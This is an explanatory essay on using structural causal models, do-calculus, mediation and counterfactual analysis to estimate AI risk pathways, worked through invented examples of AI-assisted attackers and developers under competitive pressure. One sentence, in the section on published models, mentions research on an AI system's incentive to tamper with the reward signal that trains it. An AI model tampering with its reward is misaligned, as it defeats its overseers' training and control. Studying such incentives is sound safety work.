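# Structural causal models for assessing specific AI risk pathways, and their limits

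## Risk pathways and causal models: the basic ideas

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, in which every variable depends on its direct causes and on background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Epidemiologists and social scientists use such models to work out what would happen if someone deliberately changed one of the variables. In the study of AI risk, the equations can describe a route from an AI capability to a severe harm. An analyst can then calculate the probability of the harm and how much a safeguard would lower it.

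Developers and regulators need answers of this kind. A developer considering whether to restrict a model's help with hacking wants to know how likely that help is to lead to, say, a long power cut, and how much the restriction would reduce the danger. Much of the public debate is instead about a single overall probability. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) repeats that question, word for word, to AI systems. A figure of 10% combines every route to that outcome. Two people could agree on it but disagree about whether hacking accounts for half of the danger or almost none, and neither could work out from it what a restriction on hacking would achieve.

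The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act now calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds no consensus on what those methods are.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

The definition of risk used here comes from engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario, with its probability and a measure of its damage, forms a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. A hazard is the same set without the probabilities. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great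 in a rowboat and small in the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the ship acts as a safeguard.

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and prefer to say that it is probability *and* consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them alike.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American estimate of accident probabilities at nuclear plants, complained that any list of scenarios is finite and that the worrying scenarios are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick reply by adding a last row, "other", with its own probability, which analysts should estimate from evidence like any other, including the evidence that nothing in that row has happened yet. This row, which an estimate for a single pathway doesn't cover, probably deserves more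 weight for AI than for reactors. As Jackson and colleagues point out, engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, while AI systems have general-purpose abilities and operate in open-ended settings.

### From hazard to harm

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They say risk modelling involves both building scenarios that lead step by step from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They argue that an AI model's capabilities are sources of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating AI risk continually, similarly argues that risk can change with the conditions of deployment, so no single figure describes the risk of an AI model on its own.

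A risk pathway is a stated sequence of events that leads from a source of risk to a defined harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sketches one for cyber misuse, in which the hazard is a model with offensive hacking abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. Spelled out a little further, in general terms, such a pathway could run as follows:

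1. A developer releases an AI model that can help people break into computer systems.
2. A malicious actor obtains that help despite the model's safeguards.
3. The actor attacks the operator of an essential service.
4. The attack gets past the operator's defences.
5. The disruption spreads, or lasts long enough, to cause severe harm.

Chin uses the pathway to find places for protective measures. A developer can reduce the model's abilities near the start of the pathway, an operator can strengthen its defences in the middle, and emergency planners can limit the damage near the end.

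To estimate the pathway's probability, an analyst can assume the release has happened and multiply the probabilities of the remaining steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.002, or one chance in 500. This is a pathway-conditional estimate, meaning that it covers one stated route, given its opening conditions. The multiplication is valid for any sequence of events, whether or not one step causes the next.

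The product can mislead when an analyst uses it to judge a measure. Suppose that better safeguards cut the probability of the second step from 0.5 to 0.1. Substituting the new number cuts the product fivefold, but that answer is right only if the other three probabilities stay the same, and they may well change. Safeguards probably stop clumsy actors more often than skilled ones, so those who still get through are better at breaching defences, and the 0.1 for the fourth step goes up. Some of the actors whom the safeguards stop will attack anyway with other tools, causing harm by a route outside the chain. To calculate the pathway's contraction, meaning the proportional fall in its probability under a stated measure and against a stated baseline, the analyst has to know which probabilities would stay the same.

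### A causal model with three variables

A structural causal model adds that knowledge. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model by four ingredients: background variables whose values come from outside the model, the variables that the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

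A small example, again with made-up numbers, covers the middle of the pathway. In a population of attackers, S is 1 for a skilled attacker and 0 for an unskilled one, A is 1 if the attacker uses an AI model, and Y is 1 if the attack succeeds. The background factors U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent random numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

- S = 1 if U₁ < 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Half of the attackers are skilled, for reasons outside the model.
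- A = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6 × S, and 0 otherwise. Skilled attackers use AI 80% of the time and unskilled ones 20% of the time.
- Y = 1 if U₃ < 0.05 + 0.10 × A + 0.30 × S, and 0 otherwise. An unskilled attacker without AI succeeds 5% of the time; AI adds ten percentage points and skill adds thirty. U₃ stands for everything else that decides an attack, such as whether the target had updated its software.

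The causal graph of this model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: S → A, S → Y and A → Y. Skill is a confounder, a common cause of AI use and success that would make the two correlated even if AI gave no help.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model. To represent do(A=0), a world in which no attacker has the AI model, the analyst replaces the equation for A with A = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues make the underlying assumption explicit: each mechanism stays the same unless somebody intervenes on that very mechanism. An analyst who accepts the three equations therefore also accepts that the numbers in the other two stay the same under do(A=0). This assumption would be false if attackers without AI worked to become more skilled, in which case the example is missing an arrow from A to S.

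### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. He ties these to seeing, doing and imagining, respectively. Information at one level can answer questions at that level and below, but generally not above it.

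At the level of association, an analyst reads incident reports and compares attackers who used AI with attackers who did not. In the example, 80% of AI users are skilled, compared with 20% of non-users. AI users succeed 39% of the time, and non-users succeed 11% of the time. AI use is therefore a very strong predictor of success.

The level of intervention concerns what would happen if a developer cut off access. If every attacker had the AI model, 30% of attacks would succeed; if none had it, 20% would. The model therefore raises the success rate by ten percentage points. The incident reports show a gap of 28 points between attackers with and without the model, but the rest of that gap is due to skill. Cutting off access would lower the overall success rate in the example from 25% to 20%, whereas a regulator who relied on the reported rate for attackers without the model would expect it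 to fall to 11%.

The association seen in data can even have the opposite sign from the effect of intervening. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians prescribe a drug to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one were, 40% would. The drug is harmful on average but looks helpful because it goes mostly to people who would have lived anyway.

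Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different, such as whether a successful AI-assisted attack would have failed without the AI. In the example, out of every 100 attackers who use AI, 39 succeed, and 29 of those had a low enough value of U₃ to succeed unaided. So about 74% of the successful AI-assisted attacks would have worked anyway. No experiment can check this directly, because nobody can run the same attack again with one thing changed. Pearl notes that civil courts rely on this kind of reasoning when they decide whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action. Investigators of AI incidents face the same problem, and Jackson and colleagues report that it is hard to establish how much of an incident is due to the AI system and how much to the people using it.

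### Bayesian networks and causal models

A Bayesian network is also a graph with probabilities attached, and people easily confuse it with a causal model. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. The network represents how variables are statistically related, and its arrows need not run from cause to effect.

In the attacker example, we could also draw the arrow between skill and AI use the other way, from A to S, and fill in the tables so that half of the attackers use AI, 80% of users are skilled, and 20% of non-users are. This network reproduces every observed frequency exactly. But if we read its arrows as causes, it predicts that giving every attacker the AI model would make 80% of them skilled and 39% of attacks succeed, compared with 30% in the first model. Because the incident reports fit both networks equally well, the direction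 of the arrow has to come from knowledge about attackers. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) make the general point that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations.

A network becomes a causal Bayesian network when its builder claims, and defends the claim, that its arrows run from cause to effect. According to Pearl, it can then answer questions about interventions as well as associations. Answering counterfactual questions requires the equations themselves, or at least some of their properties. In the example, U₃ stands for the same luck whether or not the attacker has AI. Suppose instead that the luck deciding an AI-assisted attack is independent of the luck deciding an unassisted one. All the success rates above stay the same, with and without intervention, but the share of successful AI-assisted attacks that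 would have worked anyway drops from 74% to 33%.

Jackson and colleagues list explicit causal structure as an advantage of Bayesian networks, but a network has this advantage only if its builder has justified reading the arrows as causes.

### Doubt about numbers and doubt about structure

The three equations above, with their numbers left unspecified, define a model family, which is a set of models that share the same variables, arrows and form of equation and differ only in their numbers. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers within one family. For example, AI might add two percentage points to an attacker's chances, or it might add twenty-five. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommends expressing such doubt as a probability curve over the possible values of a frequency. The curve starts wide and narrows as evidence comes in.

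Structural uncertainty is doubt about which family of models is right, and estimating one parameter more precisely does not remove it. Suppose that AI adds twenty points for unskilled attackers and nothing for skilled ones. Since half of the attackers are skilled, the average effect of giving AI to everyone is still ten points. But a safeguard that stops only unskilled attackers now prevents twice as many successful attacks. Other families might include defenders who also use AI, or a loop in which successful attacks encourage more attackers to use it. A standard Bayesian network cannot represent that loop without extensions, because its arrows cannot form a cycle.

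Jackson and colleagues put these choices before estimating any numbers and warn that they are hard to revisit later. Their list of candidate formats includes fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes, event trees, which work forwards from a first event, and Bayesian networks. They find no agreement on which format suits which AI risk. If two groups model the same scenario in different formats, comparing their results takes extra work. Adding detail also creates more work, because the number of pairs of parameters that might be correlated grows much faster than the number of parameters. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to forty-five.

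### What published AI risk models contain

Most published quantitative models of AI risk are either event chains, which multiply conditional probabilities along a scenario, or Bayesian networks. Jackson and colleagues compare these as the two leading proposals and describe the whole body of work as a small number of publications. Full structural causal models of how an AI capability leads to harm in society, with stated equations and interventions, appear to be rare, though there may be exceptions because the literature is young and scattered.

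Several works come close to a structural causal model in different ways. Chin's pathways are causal diagrams without probabilities. The diagrams in Convergence Analysis' *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe* attach interventions to individual steps, but the group did not design them for numerical estimates or feedback loops. *Dark Speculation* (2025) offers a formal notation for stories of catastrophic AI loss, including a counterfactual version in which a different earlier action prevents the loss.

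Interventions in the strict sense are more common in work on individual AI systems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reviews research that uses structural causal models to study incentives, such as an AI system's incentive to tamper with the reward signal that trains it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses do-notation to compare the losses from a particular action by an AI agent with the losses from a safe default. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) estimates the effect of checks, such as verifying an agent's work partway through a task, from runs in which experimenters inserted the checks at random. Random assignment breaks the link between the checks and any confounder, so comparing the runs measures the effect of intervening rather than an association. Experimenters can repeat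 an agent's task many times, but they cannot do the same with the public release of an AI model.

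## What a causal model can calculate about a pathway

Since experimenters cannot repeat a public release, analysts have to use a model to calculate what a safety measure would achieve. The calculations need little more than arithmetic. The probabilities in the examples below are invented.

### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a pathway has five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, meaning the outcome of one carries no information about the others, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%.

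Suppose the five steps in a pathway share a cause, the strength of institutions. There is a 50% chance that institutions are weak, in which case each step has a 90% chance of happening, and a 50% chance that they are strong, in which case each step has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five happen is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or 29.5%, more than nine times the 3.1% chance if the steps were independent.

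The multiplication rule still holds. If the first step happens, weak institutions are more likely, and the probability of the second step rises to 82%. The third then has a probability of 89%, and the last two have about 90% each. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives 29.5%. It is a mistake to ask a specialist about each step on its own, get 50% five times and multiply the answers. Depending on how the steps are related, five steps of 50% can have a joint probability anywhere between zero and 50%. It would be zero if, for example, the first step alarmed regulators so much that they always blocked the rest.

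Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that such dependence could arise if essential institutions rely on the same AI models or infrastructure, since their failures may then be correlated. According to Touzet and colleagues, published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. They suggest using Bayesian networks or copulas (functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one).

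A copula can reproduce the correlation between steps but doesn't represent its cause, which matters for predicting the effect of an intervention. Someone who sees the first step happen should raise the probability of the remaining four from 33% to 59%, because the first step is evidence of weak institutions. If testers deliberately bring about the first step as an exercise, the probability of the other four stays at 33%.

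### Safeguards under competitive pressure

Most of the later calculations reuse the following example. Suppose 1,000 AI developers are each about to release a model that could start a specified pathway to harm. For each developer, U is 1 if it is under strong competitive pressure, M is 1 if it adopts strong safeguards, and Y is 1 if the harm occurs within a year.

Half of the developers are under competitive pressure. A developer adopts the safeguards with probability 0.8 without pressure and 0.2 with it, since safeguards take time and a rival may release first. Without pressure, the probability of harm is 0.01 with safeguards and 0.02 without them. Under pressure, it is 0.05 with safeguards and 0.10 without them, because hurried developers also cut corners elsewhere. Pressure (U) affects both safeguards (M) and harm (Y), and safeguards affect harm, so the arrows are U → M, U → Y and M →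 Y, and pressure is a confounder. On average, the 1,000 developers divide as follows.

| Pressure | Safeguards | Developers | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 400 | 4 |
| No | No | 100 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 400 | 40 |

Comparing developers only by whether they had safeguards gives 9 harms among the 500 with them (1.8%) and 42 among the 500 without (8.4%). This 79% difference in risk overstates the effect of safeguards, because 400 of the 500 developers with safeguards were under no pressure, and few of those would have caused harm even without them.

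Under do(M=1), where every developer has safeguards, the 500 developers without pressure cause 5 harms and the 500 under pressure cause 25, for a total of 30, or 3%. Under do(M=0), where no developer has safeguards, the two groups cause 10 and 50 harms, for a total of 60, or 6%. The safeguards therefore halve the risk.

### Contraction and its baseline

As a formula, the contraction of a pathway is:

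contraction = 1 − P(harm under the measure) / P(harm under the baseline)

The contraction from universal safeguards is 1 − 0.03/0.06, or 50%, compared with a world without safeguards. But half of the developers already have safeguards, and 51 of the 1,000 currently cause harm. Compared with that 5.1% baseline, the contraction is 1 − 0.03/0.051, or 41%.

Both figures are correct. The 50% is the effect of the safeguards themselves, and the 41% is what a law requiring them would add to current practice. A legislator who heard only that the safeguards "halve the risk" would overestimate the law's effect.

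### The adjustment formula

The calculation for do(M=m) took the rate of harm in each pressure group and weighted it by that group's share of all developers. In symbols, this is the adjustment formula:

P(Y=1 | do(M=m)) = Σᵤ P(Y=1 | M=m, U=u) × P(U=u)

For m = 1 it gives 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.03. The rate that the observer sees has a different formula:

P(Y=1 | M=m) = Σᵤ P(Y=1 | M=m, U=u) × P(U=u | M=m)

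Both use the same rates of harm, but the second weights them by each pressure group's share of the developers that chose M=m. For m = 1, this gives 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.018.

The adjustment formula follows in three steps, which *Towards Out-of-Distribution Sequential Event Prediction* (2022) sets out for a problem in machine learning:

1. Split the probability of harm by level of pressure: P(Y=1 | do(M=m)) = Σᵤ P(Y=1 | do(M=m), U=u) × P(U=u | do(M=m)). This is the law of total probability and holds for any model.
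2. Replace P(U=u | do(M=m)) with P(U=u). Safeguards have no arrow to pressure, so imposing them leaves the amount of pressure unchanged.
3. Replace P(Y=1 | do(M=m), U=u) with P(Y=1 | M=m, U=u). Among developers under the same pressure, nothing links safeguards with harm except the effect of the safeguards.

An analyst could dispute the claim that safeguards leave pressure unchanged. If a law that bound every developer also slowed the race between them, the graph would need an arrow from M to U, and the formula would understate the law's effect.

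### Which variables to adjust for

Real models have more than one variable that an analyst could adjust for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* states the back-door criterion, which lets an analyst use a set of variables Z in place of U if two conditions hold. No variable in Z may be an effect of the measure, and Z must block every path between the measure and the harm that has an arrow pointing into the measure. A variable in Z blocks a path that runs through it, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. Such a variable is called a collider, and it blocks the path unless Z contains it or one of its effects.

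Ignoring these conditions can produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose an incident database lists every developer without safeguards and every developer that caused harm. In the example, all 9 listed developers with safeguards caused harm, compared with 42 of the 500 without them. Safeguards appear to increase harm, but only because developers with safeguards are listed solely if they caused harm. An analyst who studies only listed developers has adjusted for being listed, which is an effect of both safeguards and harm.

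The formula also requires every combination of values to have some chance of occurring. If no developer under pressure ever adopted safeguards, there would be no data from which to estimate the 0.05. Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects*, call this requirement the positivity assumption and consider it crucial. The assumption could well fail for the most capable AI models, since only a handful of companies build them and all may be under pressure at once.

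Adjustment is one application of a more general method, Pearl's do-calculus, which has three rules for rewriting a probability that contains do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* gives the rules in full. In the outline below, X, W, Y and Z are sets of variables. To check whether a rule applies, the analyst deletes certain arrows from the graph and sees whether X and W together block every remaining path between Y and Z.

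| Rule | Equation | Arrows to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Drop an observation | P(y \| do(x), z, w) = P(y \| do(x), w) | Those into X |
| Treat an intervention as an observation | P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(x), z, w) | Those into X and those out of Z |
| Drop an intervention | P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(x), w) | Those into X, then those into any part of Z that does not affect W |

In the derivation above, the rule for dropping an intervention justifies step 2, and the rule for treating an intervention as an observation justifies step 3.

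The rules sometimes work even when nobody has measured the confounder. Suppose safeguards reduce harm only by reducing the number of dangerous answers a model gives, and that pressure affects this number only through the safeguards. The analyst can estimate the effect of safeguards on dangerous answers and the effect of dangerous answers on harm, then combine the two without any data on pressure. According to *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012), Pearl derived both this "front-door" method and the back-door criterion from the three rules.

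Two teams proved independently in 2006 that the rules of do-calculus are complete. If the graph allows the effect of an intervention to be written in terms of ordinary probabilities, some sequence of the rules will produce the formula. Kivva and colleagues prove a similar result for effects within a subgroup, when the analyst has results from certain experiments as well as observations.

### Effects along one route

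Competitive pressure raises the risk in the example by two routes. It makes developers less likely to adopt safeguards, and it makes harm more likely whatever safeguards they have. If every developer is under pressure, written do(U=1), 9% cause harm, compared with 1.2% if none are, written do(U=0). The total effect of pressure is the difference, 7.8 percentage points. Mediation analysis divides this effect between the two routes, treating safeguards as the mediator, a variable that lies between a cause and its effect.

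*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the effect of each route by switching routes on and off. Holding variables fixed can't isolate the route through safeguards, because that route only operates if safeguards can change. To calculate the direct effect, the analyst assumes that every developer comes under pressure but keeps the safeguards it would have had without pressure. The probability of harm is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 6%, which is 4.8 percentage points above the 1.2% without pressure. To calculate the indirect effect, the analyst assumes that no developer is under pressure but each has the safeguards it would have had under pressure. The probability is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 1.8%, an increase of 0.6 points.

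The two effects add up to 5.4 points, which is 2.4 short of the total of 7.8. The gap arises because going without safeguards adds five points to the risk under pressure but only one point otherwise. An analyst who measures the effect through safeguards with the direct route on would include these 2.4 points and get 3.0. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) describes this three-way division. It also shows that the direct and indirect effects multiply to give exactly the total effect if they are expressed as ratios and the indirect effect is measured with the direct route on. Pressure multiplies the risk by 5 directly and by 1.5 through safeguards, which makes 7.5 in total, the same as 9% divided by 1.2%.

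These quantities describe policies that cut a link instead of fixing a variable. In one of Pearl's examples, a firm considers concealing a decision from a competitor. The firm needs to know the decision's direct effect, which is what it would achieve without the competitor's reaction. In the developer example, the corresponding policy would stop pressure from influencing safeguards, so developers under pressure would adopt them 80% of the time, as other developers do. Harm among developers under pressure would fall from 9% to 6%. Across all developers, it would fall from 5.1% to 3.6%, a 29% reduction.

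An event chain for the same route gives a different number, because it measures how often all the events occur rather than how much harm depends on the link between pressure and safeguards. The probability that a developer comes under pressure, goes without safeguards and then causes harm is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.10, or 4%, which is 40 harms per 1,000 developers. Cutting the link would prevent only 15 of them. Of the 400 developers under pressure without safeguards, 100 would have gone without them anyway. Safeguards would halve the harms caused by the other 300, from 30 to 15.

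With a single mediator, the analyst can calculate these effects from data if the data cover every confounder of the relationships between pressure, safeguards and harm, and if pressure does not affect any confounder of safeguards and harm. The direct effect combines being under pressure with the safeguards chosen without it, so the analyst must also assume that a developer's choice of safeguards without pressure carries no information about how likely a given set of safeguards is to fail under pressure. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no study can test this assumption, because nobody ever observes the same developer in both situations.

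When two mediators are linked, the effects of some routes can't be separated. Suppose that pressure also shortens testing, and that short testing leads both to weaker safeguards and directly to harm. There are now four routes from pressure to harm. To isolate the route through testing but not safeguards, the analyst would have to treat a developer's testing as short when calculating harm and as long when calculating its safeguards. Statisticians call a variable that must take both values a recanting witness.

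*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement. Data can generally determine the combined effect of the two routes through testing, but not their separate effects. A recent substitute for the separate effects replaces the testing time in one of the two calculations with a random draw from its distribution. The substitute can be calculated, and for some simple models it equals the true effect. In simulations of more complicated cases, however, it ranked the routes differently from the true effects in 15% to 56% of settings, depending on the scenario, and had the opposite sign in 5% to 43%. A regulator who used it to decide which route to tackle first could easily pick the wrong one.

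### Several pathways at once

An assessor who has estimated several pathways to a given harm will want to combine the estimates. If one pathway has a probability of 6% and another has 4%, the chance that at least one occurs is 10% only if the two never happen together. If they are independent, it is 9.8%.

The difference grows if the pathways share a step. Suppose both begin with the theft of an AI model, and the probability of a theft is 20%. After a theft, the pathways run to completion with probabilities of 30% and 20%, independently of each other. Their separate probabilities are still 6% and 4%, but the chance of at least one is now 8.8% rather than 10%, because adding the two double-counts the cases in which both occur. The chance of both is 1.2%, five times what it would be if the pathways were fully independent. This matters if two simultaneous disasters are much worse than one.

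Benefits can be counted twice in the same way. If better security halved the probability of theft, the probability of one pathway would fall by three percentage points and that of the other by two, but the probability of at least one occurring would fall by only 4.4 points.

Displacement is a separate problem, in which a measure that makes one pathway less likely makes another more likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that two pathways never occur together. A measure cuts the probability of the first from 6% to 3%, but some of the actors it stops turn to the second, whose probability rises from 4% to 5%. The measure halves the risk from the first pathway but reduces total risk by only 20%, from 10% to 8%.

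For pathways that never occur together, the overall contraction is the average of the separate contractions, weighted by each pathway's share of the original risk. Here the second pathway's risk grew by a quarter, which is a contraction of −25%, so the overall contraction is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × (−25%) = 20%. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk of one pathway, but claims about overall risk also require an analysis of alternative routes and shared weaknesses.

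The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an extreme case in its discussion of responsibility. Suzy and Billy both want to break a window. Billy lets Suzy go first and will throw his rock only if she doesn't throw hers. If S and B are 1 when Suzy and Billy throw and 0 when they don't, then B = 1 − S, and the window breaks if either S or B is 1. Stopping Suzy eliminates her pathway, but the window still breaks because Billy throws instead.

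In a causal graph, displacement is an arrow from a step in one pathway to a step in another, here from S to B. If two teams model the two pathways separately, neither graph can include that arrow. Each team can then report a correct contraction for its own pathway, but nobody knows how the total risk changes.

### Working backwards from one incident

After an incident, investigators want to know about one case rather than a population. Suppose a developer without strong safeguards has caused harm, and investigators do not know whether the developer was under competitive pressure. They want to know whether the harm would have happened without any pressure.

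A structural causal model can answer this if its equations include the background factors. As in the earlier example of attackers, we assume each developer has its own random numbers between 0 and 1. A developer adopts safeguards if one number is below its probability of adopting them, and causes harm if another is below its probability of harm. The calculation has three steps, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls abduction, action and prediction.

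1. Abduction: update the background factors to fit what happened. Of the 42 harms at developers without safeguards, 40 were at developers under pressure, so the probability of pressure in this case is 95%. If there was pressure, the number that decides safeguards must have been at least 0.2, and the number that decides harm must have been below 0.10.
2. Action: replace the equation for pressure with U = 0.
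3. Prediction: run the altered model with the updated background factors. Of the 40 developers under pressure, 30 would have adopted safeguards without it, and 3 of those would still have caused harm. The other 10 would have gone without safeguards regardless, and 2 of them would still have caused harm. The 2 developers that were never under pressure are unaffected.

Of the 42 harms, 7 would have happened even without competitive pressure, so there is an 83% chance that the harm under investigation would not have happened without it.

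With an intervention, the analyst observes the world after somebody has acted, whereas the observations for a counterfactual come from a world in which nobody has intervened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a patient. If doctors gave her a drug and saw that she didn't recover, the probability that she recovered is trivially zero. If they know only that she didn't recover, the probability that she would have recovered with the drug depends on what her illness suggests about her immune system and on whether she had already taken the drug.

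The same procedure also answers simpler questions. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), skipping the action step gives a calculation about associations, and skipping the abduction step gives one about interventions.

Without the equations, the example's probabilities imply only that the probability that safeguards would have prevented a given harm is between 50% and 100%. American civil courts ask whether an injury would more likely than not have been avoided, so a range that starts at exactly 50% leaves almost every case open to argument.

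### What this gives a risk assessor

In the developer example, the conditional probabilities for the sequence of pressure, missing safeguards and harm multiply to 4%. Making safeguards universal prevents this sequence, so its contraction is 100%. But 30 in every 1,000 developers would still cause harm with safeguards in place, 25 of them under pressure.

With the causal model, the assessor can compare several measures using the same few numbers:

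| Measure | Harms per 1,000 developers | Contraction against the present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | – |
| Raise adoption under pressure to 80% | 36 | 29% |
| Make safeguards universal | 30 | 41% |
| Remove competitive pressure | 12 | 76% |
| Remove pressure and make safeguards universal | 10 | 80% |

Removing pressure reduces risk far more than requiring safeguards, because pressure raises the risk by both routes. The effects of the two measures also can't simply be added together. Universal safeguards prevent 21 harms on their own but only 2 once pressure has been removed, so their value depends on what else a government does.

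The assessor can also test an objection. Suppose a critic argues that developers forced to adopt safeguards will take more risks elsewhere, so that those under pressure will cause harm 7% of the time instead of 5%. The assessor can represent this by letting the equation for harm depend on whether a developer chose the safeguards or had to adopt them. Of the 500 developers under pressure, the 400 newly obliged to have safeguards would cause 28 harms and the 100 that already had them would cause 5. With 5 more among the developers without pressure, the total is 38, and the reduction in harms from making safeguards universal falls from 41% to 25%. The two sides then know that they disagree about how developers respond to compulsion, and can look for evidence on that.

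## Causal questions that data alone cannot settle

The calculations about the 1,000 developers assumed that the analyst knew the equations and could see which developers were under competitive pressure. A real analyst may have only a record of who adopted safeguards and who caused harm. In the example, that record shows 9 harms among the 500 developers with safeguards and 42 among the 500 without. Some causal questions cannot be answered from such a record, however long it becomes. Mathematicians have worked out which ones, and which further assumptions would make them answerable.

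### Three models that fit one record

Each of these models reproduces the record exactly:

- Confounded: this is the model used so far, with competitive pressure as the confounder.
- Direct: pressure plays no part. Developers adopt safeguards at random, and the safeguards cut the risk of harm from 8.4% to 1.8%.
- Inert: safeguards do nothing. Half of the developers are careful, and these always adopt safeguards but would cause harm 1.8% of the time anyway. The rest never adopt them and would cause harm 8.4% of the time either way.

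| Model | Harm if no developer has safeguards | Harm if every developer has them | Contraction against the present 5.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 6.0% | 3.0% | 41% |
| Direct | 8.4% | 1.8% | 65% |
| Inert | 5.1% | 5.1% | 0% |

More data of the same kind would not help the analyst choose among the three models, because all three predict the same figures. They differ only in the effect they predict for a law requiring safeguards.

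Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is the normal one. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a given true model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the true one on all lower-level facts also matches it on all higher-level facts. If intervention collapsed to association, we could work out the effects of policies from correlations alone. The theorem implies that the models in which any such collapse occurs have measure zero among all structural causal models of the same variables, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one of them. The proof assumes little more than that there are finitely many variables and that no variable affects itself through a loop.

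For every causal model, without exception, another model implies the same observed frequencies but a different answer to some question about interventions. In one of the chapter's examples, treatment and recovery are unrelated in the data, and half of the patients recover. If the treatment does nothing, giving it to everyone leaves the recovery rate at one half. But the same data would arise if the treatment could help a quarter of all patients recover and none of them receive it in ordinary practice. Giving it to everyone would then raise the recovery rate to three quarters. A regulator faces the same difficulty with developers who never adopt safeguards voluntarily, since there are no data on how safeguards would work for them.

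The theorem guarantees only that some question at the higher level stays open, so an analyst who can defend a causal graph may still be able to answer a particular one. Bareinboim and colleagues show that if the graph is known and no two variables share a hidden cause, the effect of every intervention can be calculated from observations. In the example, the analyst would have to measure pressure and argue that nothing else influences both safeguards and harm. Bareinboim (2025) explains that whether a causal quantity can be calculated depends jointly on the question, the assumed model and the datasets, so having a lot of data is never enough by itself.

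### Arrows that observations cannot orient

An analyst may have measured every relevant variable and still be unable to tell which causes which, as with skill and AI use in the attacker example. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, which are statements that one variable carries no information about another once certain others are known. If the equations can take any form, Markov equivalent graphs can produce exactly the same sets of frequencies.

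In an example adapted from Bareinboim and colleagues, public concern about AI, the strictness of regulation and spending on safety are each high in half of countries. Concern matches regulation in 90% of countries, and regulation matches spending in 90%, with the mismatches independent of each other. In one graph, concern leads to regulation, which leads to spending. In the reversed graph, companies that already spend heavily on safety lobby for rules that bind their rivals, and the new rules alert the public. Both graphs imply that concern and spending are independent given regulation, and both fit the frequencies perfectly. A campaign that made concern high everywhere would make spending high in 82% of countries if the first graph is right, but would leave it high in only 50% if the reversed graph is right.

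A third graph, in which regulation drives both concern and spending, is equivalent to these two. A fourth, in which concern and spending each affect regulation but not each other, is not, because it implies that concern and spending are unrelated overall but related among countries with the same regulation. In general, two graphs without hidden common causes are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected.

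The order of events can settle which way causation runs. If an attack came before a power cut, the power cut did not cause the attack. Timing helps less with lasting conditions that develop side by side, such as public concern and a company's safety culture, and it does not rule out hidden common causes.

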